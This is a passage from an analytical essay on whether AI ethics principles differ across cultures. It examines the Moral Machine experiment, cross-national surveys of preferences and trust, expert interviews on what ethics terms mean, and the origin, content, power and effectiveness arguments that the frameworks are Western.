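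The evidence from China is less direct. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examines academic papers, 110 of which refer to guidelines. Of those, 40 cite the EU's ethics guidelines and 21 cite the Chinese government's principles. Chinese academics were clearly reading European texts, but they did not necessarily draft the Chinese ones. The Beijing principles came out a month after the final EU guidelines, which left little time to copy them, though the EU draft had been public since the previous December.

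Younas interprets this kind of exchange more favourably. From reading more than 100 frameworks, he concludes that cultures are producing a shared ethics together, and he treats the similarities between documents as evidence of that dialogue. He may be right, since people often borrow an idea because they agree with it. But similarities alone do not show who influenced whom, or whether both sides had an equal say. He also credits UNESCO's Recommendation with encouraging the exchange. It may have done so since 2021, but it cannot explain why lists were already similar in 2019.

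Drafting records would help distinguish borrowing from independent agreement. Researchers could look for identical phrases, check the dates and ask committee members what they had read. Changes to borrowed text would be especially informative. If the Thai drafters started from a company's list and added competitiveness themselves, the addition would be better evidence of their priorities than the principles they left alone. If two committees arrived at the same requirements without seeing each other's work, that would be strong evidence of independent agreement. Such cases have become hard to find because almost every drafter can now read dozens of earlier lists.

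When guidelines are loosely worded, testing whether they share a value means giving drafters from several regions the same case and comparing their decisions. Suppose a company wants to train a diagnostic system on health records from a village. The household head has agreed, but nobody has asked his adult daughter. The drafters would decide whether using her records respects "privacy". If drafters in Beijing, Delhi, Accra and Brussels all said no, they would share more than a word, even if they gave different reasons. If they disagreed, the appearance of privacy in 47 of 84 documents would be very weak evidence that the regions share a value. None of the surveys could run this test, because the researchers worked from published texts.

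Some agreement may also come from the technology itself. Many AI systems are hard to explain, make mistakes and need large amounts of personal data wherever people use them, so most guidelines are likely to include transparency, safety and privacy. But people who recognise the same problem can still disagree about how much it matters or who should solve it.

UNESCO's negotiations are the closest thing to a real test of whether regions agree on values, because governments had to agree on exact words. They used an open-ended phrase to cover their disagreement about discrimination, but they strengthened the protection against harm. Loose wording probably explains much of the agreement on fairness. The agreement that AI should not harm people seems more substantial, though it seems to weaken when someone has to decide what counts as harm.

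## Do people in different cultures expect different things of AI?

What people want from AI may differ from what committees were willing to write in guidelines. Researchers have asked people in many countries to choose between outcomes, rate their trust in AI or say what a value means to them. In the largest studies, people from different countries mostly favoured the same things, but to different degrees. There is less evidence on whether they mean different things by words such as "privacy", because few researchers have studied this.

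### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a game called the Moral Machine online. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.6 million decisions by players in 233 countries and territories.

Each player saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course or swerve, and either way someone would die. In one case, it would kill either three elderly people crossing against the signal or a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. Players chose the outcome they preferred in each of 13 cases per session. The software varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Because it combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected players' choices.

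The researchers measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, the difference was 0.49, so players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older about 25%. If players had ignored age, the difference would have been 0.

Players most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

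### How much countries differed

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status, while those in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for both. Southern players also had a stronger preference than others for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters gave similar weight to whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

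The three clusters differ mainly in how strongly people hold the same preferences. Awad and colleagues plotted the preference for sparing the young in 87 countries, and the scores ran from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means that players spared the younger group about 70% of the time in some countries and about 80% in others. Even in the countries with the strongest preference, players spared the older group about a fifth of the time, so the split within each country was larger than the gap between most countries. Some of those choices had little to do with age, since a player might have spared an older group because it was crossing legally.

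The project's website can make the differences look larger than they are because it rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. On this scale, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists Japan at 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States at 0.68. Japan's score means only that its players had the weakest preference among the 117 countries ranked, but a reader could easily conclude that they did not care how many people died.

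The more a country differed culturally from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices differed from American ones. The correlation across 72 countries was 0.49, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Players from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives, and those from collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young.

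Almost 493,000 players also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. These characteristics had only small effects on their choices, and none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, but women did so more. People within a country may still have disagreed, because two people of the same age, sex and religion can make opposite choices.

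### Who played, and what the game left out

The players were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues report that about 70% were men, and that most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. They argue that such people are the most likely to adopt driverless cars early, that the clusters match cultural groupings from earlier research, and that they reweighted the American data to match the census. The match with earlier research is good evidence that the differences are real, but weaker evidence of their size, because young graduates with internet access may resemble their counterparts abroad more than they resemble older people in their own countries.

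The game was also artificial, because its scenarios left no doubt about who was a child or an executive and who would die. Awad and colleagues conceded that this was technologically unrealistic, but said they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable.

The game also gave players no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the answers of 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants who had to choose which group a car should save gave answers close to the Moral Machine's, with 87.7% saving women over men. Among those who could also say that the car should treat both groups equally, 97.9% chose that option for men and women.

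In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey because the first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. When Bigman and Gray changed the third answer in a follow-up, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

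The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The most common answer for sex, fitness and social status was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, but this was not the case for age. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result, but the pattern was similar among players who moved them.

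Both teams found that people do not want cars to consider sex, fitness or social status, and the teams disagree mainly about age. The Southern cluster differed from the others partly in its preferences on sex, fitness and status, and those preferences might also shrink if players there could choose equality. Bigman and Gray tested only two Western countries, and the slider results combined all countries, so neither shows whether this would happen.

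Even an accurate survey would not show that a preference is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that people's preferences are facts, and adding them together does not turn them into moral principles. *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that following regional intuitions may lead to relativism, and following the majority's may lead to discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine a version of the game in which players had to choose between Black and white people. The results might reveal racial bias, but few people would want a car to act on it.

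Awad and colleagues largely agree. They say public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, but policymakers need to know them because people may reject cars whose rules they find unacceptable. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving, for example, prohibit distinctions based on age, and the researchers expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. This is a good reason to run the survey, because a government could use the results to prepare a better explanation of the German rule without changing it.

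Research on older trolley problems, in which a person decides whether to sacrifice one life to save several, supports the general pattern. Across 42 countries, people shared a broad pattern of judgments but differed in how readily they accepted a sacrifice. They accepted it less readily where people must be more careful not to alienate their friends and partners, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice someone makes a person look trustworthy. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) also reports that the circumstances of the act influenced judgments in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. Neither result tests the Moral Machine's findings on age or status.

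### Which principles people choose

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied uses of AI that many people will encounter, such as getting a diagnosis or a loan. Its 829 participants (246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia) each imagined dealing with AI in medicine, banking or education, then chose between two systems 11 times. Each system's description included four of the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in guidelines, worded as short phrases such as "designed to be fair in operation".

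The table gives the average weight of six principles and each country's difference from that average. The weights are relative to solidarity, which has a weight of 0. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Principle | Average weight | US | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.15* | +0.14* |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.08* | −0.01 |
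| Transparency | 0.16 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Trust | 0.15 | +0.10* | 0.00 | −0.08* | −0.02 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.14 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.16* | +0.20* |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.05 | +0.07 | −0.03 | −0.08* | +0.04 |

These weights are small. They imply that if two systems differed only in that one came with a promise of privacy, about 59% of the Australians would choose that one, compared with 56% of the Germans and 52% of the Chinese participants. Freedom and autonomy ranked ninth of the 11 principles overall, two places lower than in Jobin and colleagues' count of guidelines.

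The Chinese results need careful interpretation. Chinese participants gave less weight to nearly everything, which could mean that they cared less or that they answered less consistently, since inconsistent answers shrink all the weights in this kind of model. They also came from a different online panel. But inconsistency alone would not change the order of the principles. In China, fairness and transparency came first and privacy fifth, which suggests a real difference in ranking, although the weights are close enough that chance could explain some of the order.

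The AI's purpose affected people's priorities about as much as their country did. In medicine, the weight people gave to avoiding harm rose by 0.15, almost exactly as much as it fell in China. In banking, fairness became the most important principle. A guideline that treated a diagnostic tool and a loan system alike could therefore fail to match people's priorities even within one country.

Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants by their choices, without using their nationality. They found four types:

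- 47% showed little preference for any principle except responsibility.
- 32% gave moderate weight to nearly all of them.
- 13% cared above all about privacy.
- 8% cared above all about avoiding harm.

Nationality affected which group a person was likely to belong to. Chinese participants were about 16 percentage points more likely than average to be in the largest group, and Australians were about 12 points less likely.

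The four types described people's choices better than country and use did. On a common score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity, where lower is better, a model with the four types scored 12,148, a model that ignored country and use scored 12,403, and a model with separate weights for each country and use scored 12,660. By this measure, including country and use did not improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Another statistical test did favour including them, and the types had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the choices themselves. Still, a designer who knew only that a user was Chinese or German would know little about what that person wanted.

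### Trust in AI

The broadest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered trust in AI across 47 countries. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that, overall, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary.

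Trust was highest in emerging economies. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that only 30% of people in Australia believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country. This fits the weight Australians gave to privacy and avoiding harm in the choice experiment. But trust is a poor measure of values, because two people who care equally about their health may trust a diagnostic system differently if only one has a good doctor nearby.

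Countries grouped together as "Western" also differ. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of AI for emotional support in seven countries, people in the United Kingdom and the United States reported more trust, use and benefits than people in mainland Europe. The Dutch gave the lowest ratings, while German, French and Spanish respondents did not differ significantly from one another.

How much countries differ can also depend on people's experience with AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares German and American views on moderating what AI systems produce. Americans held similar views regardless of their experience with AI. Germans with little experience supported moderation much less than Germans with a lot, so the gap between the two countries depended on how experienced the Germans were.

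Researchers need data from many countries, as well as many people, to show that culture explains a difference. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how humanlike its people found AI. That is slightly higher than the Moral Machine's 0.49, but it is based on ten data points instead of 72, so it could easily be due to chance.

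### What experts mean by the words

Choice experiments usually give everyone the same definition of a value, so they cannot show whether people would define it differently. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries: Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. They asked each expert to define five common AI ethics terms "based on your cultural context".

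| Term | How the experts tended to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Something families and communities negotiate together, taking account of their shared reputation and well-being |
| Transparency | A way to build trust, by letting people question decisions and hold someone accountable |
| Fairness | Access to AI, representation in its data and a say in its design |
| Bias | The imposition of outsiders' values and knowledge, as well as unbalanced data |
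| Explainability | Explanations that make sense in local languages and everyday life |

One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uncomfortable about sharing their data. Publishing the software's code would probably not have helped these farmers, though it would satisfy some definitions of transparency. The same expert said that privacy laws recognise only the individual, while their own community's idea of privacy includes the group. Governments removed a similar idea, collective privacy, from UNESCO's draft.

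The interviews show that people who know AI well can give these words meanings that guidelines often neglect, but not how common those meanings are in any country. Oguine and colleagues identified 62 people for their knowledge of a particular culture, and only 14 completed an interview. Most of the countries had only one interviewee, and none of the countries was in East Asia or the Middle East. An expert may also describe a community differently than its other members would, and the same may be true of the household heads in Ghana and Kenya.

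The question encouraged the experts to look for cultural differences. Only one participant came from the United States and one from France, so the study could not check whether Westerners would give similar answers. Many probably would, at least on some terms. The Internet Society connects fairness with economic opportunities for everyone, and an American farmer might also want to know why a tool predicts rain. The collective account of privacy is the most likely to reflect a real difference in meaning, because a rule that protects individuals can leave a group exposed.

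A broader survey, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), found that the meaning of "culture" also varies by region. People in Asian countries explained it with words such as "nation", "ancestors" and "heritage", while people in sub-Saharan Africa emphasised language and practices. A developer who promised to respect culture might therefore raise different expectations in each region.

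### Which kind of difference has the strongest support?

Differences in how people rank or weigh shared values have the strongest support of the four kinds described at the start. The Moral Machine team found these differences across 130 countries, and Carroll and colleagues used a different method and found them in four countries. Most of the differences were modest, and they rarely put a whole country on the opposite side of a question.

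Different circumstances may explain part of these rankings. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that these players see more people break rules and fewer people punished for it. If they are right, the players may value the law as much as anyone but expect less from it, and their judgments could change as institutions improve. Surveys taken at one time cannot separate the effects of values from those of circumstances, but researchers could learn more by following people who move between countries or by repeating the questions after conditions change.

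People in different cultures could plausibly mean different things by words like "privacy", but this is poorly tested. Researchers could ask ordinary people in several countries about the earlier case of anonymous data on a village's HIV rate. If people in one country called it a breach of privacy and people in another called it harmful but not a breach, they would be using the word "privacy" differently.

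None of these studies found a value that people hold in one country but lack in another. However, Carroll and colleagues could not have found one outside their list of 11 values, which came mostly from European and North American guidelines. Oguine and colleagues let experts add their own values, and the experts added respect, community and collective well-being. People everywhere would recognise these values, so these additions are better evidence of what guidelines leave out than of what other cultures lack.

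## Are the frameworks Western, and is that a good objection to them?

Critics often call AI ethics frameworks Western. They may mean that mostly Western people wrote the principles, that the principles assume a Western idea of the person, that rich countries use the principles to keep power over poorer ones, or that people outside the West will not follow them. Each of these arguments needs different evidence. The argument about authorship is the weakest. The arguments about content and power hold up, but in a narrower form than critics usually give them. The argument that people will not follow the principles is plausible but almost untested.

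### Does it matter who wrote the principles?

The argument from origin runs as follows:

1. Most AI ethics frameworks come from Western authors and institutions.
2. Moral principles hold only for the culture that produced them.
3. Therefore, the principles in most frameworks do not hold for the rest of the world.

Most of the frameworks are Western. In *Escaping the Western Cosm-Ethical Hegemony*, Goffi (2021) counts 57 Western documents among the 84 that Jobin and colleagues surveyed, although the West has just over 15% of the world's population.

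The second premise, that an idea is valid only where it began, is much harder to defend, and many critics would not want it to be true. Goffi, for example, hopes that Buddhist, Ubuntu, Shinto and Islamic ideas will enrich the worldwide debate, which requires that they be valid outside the cultures they came from. If they can be, then people outside the West can also learn from Western thinkers such as Kant.

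A more careful critic could treat a principle's origin as a reason to doubt it, without claiming that the origin refutes it. *Do Human Rights Apply to China?* raises this doubt about John Rawls, an American philosopher who held that a just society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains. The paper links individualism like his to Greek, Judaeo-Christian and Kantian thought, and to events such as the rise of industrial capitalism and the conflict between church and state. On this account, many cultures may value equality, but giving priority to liberty could be peculiar to the West.

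This history should worry drafters who accept a principle only because it seems obvious to them. If their upbringing would have made it seem obvious even if it were wrong, its obviousness is poor evidence. But most principles in AI frameworks have other support. Someone in Accra can lose a job or a marriage over a leaked health record as easily as someone in Brussels, which is a good reason for confidentiality no matter who first wrote the rule. The same doubt applies to every other tradition. Confucian ethics, for example, has its own history, including long arguments with Daoists, Legalists and Mohists.

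Dignity is an example of a concept whose vagueness matters more than its origin. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* points to its roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, and asks whether a global AI ethics needs it. But Coeckelbergh notes that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Drafters would have to define the word even if it had come from outside the West.

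### Do the principles assume a separate individual?

The argument from content concerns what the principles require:

1. The frameworks mainly protect each individual's choices, data and interests.
2. In many cultures, people understand themselves through their relationships and make important decisions with their family or community.
3. Therefore, the frameworks neglect or damage things that these cultures value.

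Sabelo Mhlambi gives this argument a philosophical basis in Ubuntu. Mhlambi argues that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view that rationality is what makes someone a person. In Ubuntu, people show that they are persons by strengthening their relationships with others, as Wright (2020) explains in a *Research summary* of Mhlambi's paper. *From Rationality to Relationality* (Mhlambi, 2020) concludes that the harms of AI, and of automated decisions in particular, violate this relational personhood.

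Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to many people in one neighbourhood. A critic who thinks mainly about individuals would ask whether each score was accurate and whether each applicant could appeal. Someone who followed Mhlambi would also ask how the refusals affected the neighbourhood. Perhaps people can no longer lend to relatives or keep open the shops where they meet. This damage could occur even if every score were accurate.

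However, Mhlambi mainly criticizes an assumption behind the development of AI that few ethics frameworks depend on. The frameworks rarely say what makes someone a person, and their protections cover infants and people with advanced dementia, who may not reason well. The argument gives drafters a reason to add damage to relationships to their lists of harms, but much less reason to remove protections for individuals.

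Dotan (2022), in *Global AI Ethics*, describes an objection by Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman to a common definition of autonomy, under which individuals have the right to decide for themselves which treatment to receive. Carman and Rosman point out that in many African cultures, family members and authority figures take part in such decisions. They ask people to be sensitive in how they adopt and adapt the principle, rather than to reject it.

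The second example, from Angie Abdilla and colleagues, concerns Aboriginal Australian traditions in which people avoid speaking to their in-laws or exchanging goods with them. A smart fridge that shared food with its owner's mother-in-law could break this rule. Asking each user to accept the terms of service would not prevent this, because nobody would have asked how the users were related. Engineers who knew about the rule could probably accommodate it with a setting.

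Some complaints about content concern secularism rather than individualism. Dotan also describes a course that Junaid Qadir and Muhammad Suleman developed for students in Pakistan because they found guidelines such as IEEE's too secular. Adding a principle about community would not meet their objection. Critics can therefore mean different faults by "Western", depending on what they are comparing the frameworks with.

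### Fearful West, hopeful Japan

Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, find a different kind of Western bias. They divide the eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues' survey into two groups. The five most common, such as transparency and privacy, guard against dangers. The six rarer ones, such as doing good and solidarity, describe what people might gain. They associate the first group with Western caution and the second with Japanese optimism.

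Much of Jecker and Nakazawa's evidence comes from popular culture. In *R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", a robot orders the others to exterminate humanity. Japan's most famous early robot, the comic-book hero Mighty Atom, is a friendly boy who defends the country. When Sony stopped making parts for its robot dog AIBO in 2014, owners turned to a repair company that used dogs beyond repair as "organ donors" for others, and a 450-year-old Buddhist temple held funerals for the donors. Jecker and Nakazawa also mention Japan's shortage of workers, which gives people a practical reason to welcome robots.

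In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of people in Japan said AI had been good for society, compared with 47% in the United States. This is a real difference, but opinion was also divided within each country. The Japanese reviewers of IEEE's first draft worried about accidents, liability and weapons, much as Western reviewers might.

Jecker and Nakazawa say that international guidance neglects values that fit Japan, including freedom, autonomy and dignity. This is almost the reverse of the usual criticism that frameworks put too much weight on the individual. Critics who agree that the frameworks are Western can still give drafters nearly opposite advice.

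Another, simpler explanation for the emphasis on harm is that guidelines usually exist to prevent something from going wrong. A food hygiene code, for example, focuses on bacteria because its purpose is to prevent illness, not because its writers place little value on the pleasure of eating. If Jecker and Nakazawa are right, the four Japanese documents in the survey should mention benefits more often than similar Western ones do. Four documents would not prove much, but the comparison would be more direct than one based on films and comics.

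Jecker and Nakazawa recommend keeping all eleven principles and expanding the rarer six, using goals from the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme. Some of these goals match the principles poorly. Under freedom and autonomy they list autonomous robots, but a robot's ability to act without supervision is different from a person's freedom. They interpret solidarity as including robots in families, whereas it usually means people supporting one another.

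Their proposal still addresses a gap. A framework that lists only dangers doesn't help a hospital decide when a benefit is worth a risk. India's committee tried to fill this gap with its principle of "innovation over restraint", and a European committee could do the same without adopting any Japanese tradition.

### How individualist are the frameworks?

Solidarity was the rarest principle in Jobin and colleagues' survey, so there is little support for the defenders' reply that many frameworks mention it as well as individual rights. But fewer than half the documents mentioned freedom or autonomy. Most frameworks seem to focus less on either the community or personal freedom than on properties of the technology, such as transparency and safety.

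A better reply is that communal traditions also protect individuals. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, finds that communal relationships and human dignity are prized in nearly all published versions of sub-Saharan African ethics. Segun thinks both values may conflict with companies' motives for adopting AI, which is different from saying that African ethics conflicts with individual rights. *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* criticises Western individualism but combines group well-being with the intrinsic value of each person. A rule that stopped relatives from consenting on behalf of a patient who is capable of deciding could therefore be compatible with Ubuntu.

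These are scholars' accounts of their traditions, and a village household head might disagree with them. Still, they show that critics cannot simply treat Western thought as individualist and African thought as communal. Smuha, who coordinated the EU's expert group, also rejects the complaint that human rights are too Western and individualistic to guide AI.

The content argument holds as a claim about what the frameworks leave out. Most have no principle for harm to a group whose members can't be identified, and few explain how a family can take part in a decision without taking it over. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of responsible AI from an African perspective, lists other omissions, including ujamaa, an idea of cooperative economics, and umunna, which concerns family and social ties. Ubuntu did influence UNESCO's text, so some of the scholars covered in the review exaggerate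 when they say African values are totally absent from global frameworks. The review blames such omissions on who produces knowledge about AI, who sets the standards and who gets consulted.

### Do global principles extend colonial power?

The argument from power concerns the relationship between those who write rules and those who live under them:

1. Rich countries and their companies control most AI technology and have the most influence over its rules.
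2. Poorer countries, many of them former colonies, depend on this technology but have little say.
3. Rules written under these conditions will tend to serve the people who wrote them.
4. Therefore, global AI principles risk continuing colonial relationships by other means.

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. It distinguishes metropoles, the centres of power, from peripheries, which have less power and contest the centres' authority. A metropole can be a government or a technology company. Countries on the periphery may end up with rules that do not suit their needs, and early movers may already have an advantage over countries that adopt rules late.

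Mohamed and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its methods in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was weaker than in the United Kingdom. They call this "ethics dumping", which means exporting harmful practices to places with fewer safeguards. People in Kenya would have been better off if British privacy rules had protected them too, so an objection to colonial power can be a reason to apply a Western rule more widely.

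Mohamed and colleagues also cite the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows. They report that these countries did not see their interests and priorities in the text. Yet at the same summit, the G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The three governments seem to have objected to giving up control over data, not to values such as fairness or transparency.

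Goffi directs the charge at the European Union. He calls it a "moral crusader" that cannot compete with American and Chinese technology and so tries to gain influence by setting norms. He calls this "cosm-ethics", a pun on cosmetics, because people apply the language of ethics to their interests like make-up. As evidence, he cites EU documents that treat trust as a way to increase the use of AI and make Europe more competitive. He also quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, who called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry".

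This is good evidence of mixed motives, but they do not make a rule bad. A carmaker that fits better brakes to sell more cars still protects pedestrians. Goffi would need to show that a European principle gives Europeans an unfair advantage or leaves others worse protected. For example, a company in Ghana might have to pay for an expensive European audit before it could sell a safe product. Pak-Hang Wong's earlier argument about standards concerns the same danger.

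Goffi also goes further than he needs to by denying that universal values exist. He argues that if they did, nobody would struggle to agree on global rules. But governments that all value clean air still argue about who should pay for it. He cites Jobin and colleagues' finding that no principle appeared in every document, although authors can hold values they don't mention. He also calls respect for cultural diversity an "essential imperative", which is itself a value he expects everyone to accept.

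### Who decides, and for whom?

Defenders can answer the power argument by separating who decides from what they decide. If an assembly in which every country had an equal say adopted the EU's privacy principle word for word, much of the objection would disappear. On this view, critics of colonial power should demand a different procedure and wait to see whether it produces different principles.

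People who have not taken part in drafting a framework may have concerns for which the drafters have no words. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) calls a related problem "hermeneutical injustice", a wrong done to people when the accepted concepts do not let them explain what has happened to them. A village harmed by anonymous health data might have this difficulty if officials recognised only breaches of an individual's privacy. The paper proposes that regional perspectives should inform global regulation through an institution that the United Nations might host.

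But including every country is not enough. UNESCO gave all its member states a say, yet the reference to collective privacy was removed during the negotiations. Goffi would prefer "grassroots" decisions to ones made by diplomats, with a neutral body to mediate between regions. This would include more people, but someone would still have to decide who speaks for the grassroots. In the Kenyan households described earlier, women said little when men were present.

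The term "Global South" can make this problem worse. It usually covers Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, although some writers use it for marginalised people anywhere. For *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners and found that the term often makes more than 70 countries sound alike and suggests that they are behind in technology and regulation. A South African interviewee complained that China builds internet infrastructure in Africa under the label of the Global South, but that "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same". A Chinese delegate could therefore fill a seat for the Global South without representing the countries that buy Chinese equipment.

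Interviewees often felt they had to use the term to get attention from Western readers. Funding adds to this pressure. Meta, for instance, funds AI ethics research in Africa, India and Latin America, and Radiya-Dixit and Christin warn that such work may serve the company's priorities over local needs. They accept that the label can temporarily unite people seeking funding or influence, but for most purposes they recommend naming the particular country or community. They doubt that a substitute such as "Majority World" would help for long. Mohamed and colleagues similarly warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest".

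### Will people follow rules that are not theirs?

The argument from effectiveness is a prediction about behaviour:

1. People are unlikely to follow ethical rules that they do not recognise as their own.
2. People in many countries do not recognise global AI principles as their own.
3. Therefore, the principles will not work in those countries.

Abhishek Gupta and Victoria Heath made a version of this argument in *MIT Technology Review*. In a passage that the privacy association IAPP quotes, they warned that organisations that ignore regional differences may produce standards that are "at best, meaningless and ineffective". *Neuroethics and AI ethics* (2024) adds that aiming to be universal can hide cultural differences that affect whether a framework succeeds, and that some communities may see too much emphasis on consensus as a kind of colonialism.

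There is little evidence that developers or officials disobey ethical principles because the principles are foreign. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026) reports interviews about developing and using AI, in which participants consistently said that systems must fit the local culture. One wanted to know whether a proposed product would "respect the culture and tradition of that particular region". These opinions are useful to designers, but they concern products and do not show why anyone would disobey an ethical principle.

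Researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for failure. Goffi quotes Thilo Hagendorff's answer to whether guidelines influence decisions about AI: "No, most often not". If Western developers ignore Western guidelines, cultural distance cannot be the main reason. Weak institutions are another possible cause. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* points out that many governance models assume strong regulators, mature infrastructure and a domestic AI industry. A country without inspectors would struggle to enforce even a rule that everyone supported.

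Facebook's role in Myanmar shows how circumstances can matter more than values. In Dotan's summary of her argument, Chinmayi Arun notes that the platform came from a setting where users could check stories against an independent press. In Myanmar, the state heavily controlled the press, and military officials used Facebook to spread hatred of Muslims. The people they targeted needed the company to anticipate what would happen in a country without a free press, and would hardly have rejected a principle against harm because of where it came from.

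It also matters whose behaviour is at issue, because most frameworks give instructions to developers, companies and governments, and only indirectly to the public. Whether a principle works can therefore depend more on whether engineers follow it and distant companies have a reason to care than on whether it seems natural to villagers.

A trial could separate these explanations. Researchers could take similar hospitals in one country, give them all the same rules and support, and explain the rules to half of them through a local tradition. They could count how often staff obtained proper consent before using patients' data. If the hospitals with the local explanation did better, that would be much stronger evidence than interviews that such explanations help. If there was no difference, money for inspectors might achieve more than rewriting the principles.

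### Culture as an excuse

One objection to critics of the frameworks is that governments can use culture to excuse abuses. Pak-Hang Wong takes this objection seriously in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), although his earlier work criticised standards for excluding local values. He distinguishes two forms of the excuse, in which an official claims either that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

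A cultural defence of an AI system is more convincing when it comes from people who bear the harm and are free to disagree. Suppose a government installs facial recognition cameras in a district where an ethnic minority lives. It could say that people there have no tradition of privacy, which researchers could check by asking the residents, provided it was safe for them to answer. Or it could say that its people value order above privacy, but this may be the view of the majority, while the minority bears most of the loss of privacy.

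The same dispute divided governments long before AI. Much of Africa was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. By the 1990s, some Asian leaders were arguing that human rights practice should make room for "Asian values". According to Nickel's *Human Rights* (2020), these leaders wanted to give less weight to fundamental freedoms, democratic participation and in some cases women's rights, but not to abolish all human rights. They also wanted Western governments to stop criticising them.

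The dispute was sharpest at a world conference in Vienna in 1993, where countries including Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran asked for allowances for cultural and economic differences. Western representatives tended to see these requests as excuses for repression. The conference declared that all human rights are "universal, indivisible and interdependent". It also asked states to bear national and regional differences in mind, but said they must protect all human rights whatever their political or cultural system. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI makes almost the same compromise.

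Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) observes that states accused of violations such as genocide or slavery usually deny them and seldom appeal to their traditions. Cultural arguments are more common over rights that lack universal agreement, where the differences are often about priority. Cultural excuses are hard to detect because they tend to appear in the same areas as sincere disagreements.

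Defenders of human rights cannot ignore culture just because it can be used as an excuse. Wong concludes that they have to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, adds that people agree widely on the Universal Declaration only in general terms, and that they would agree on ethics at that level too. Agreeing that everyone has a right to privacy, for example, does not settle whether researchers may speak to a household head first. Human rights also protect culture. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, treat cultural rights and the right to development as part of human rights governance, so a dispute about a local custom can involve rights on both sides.

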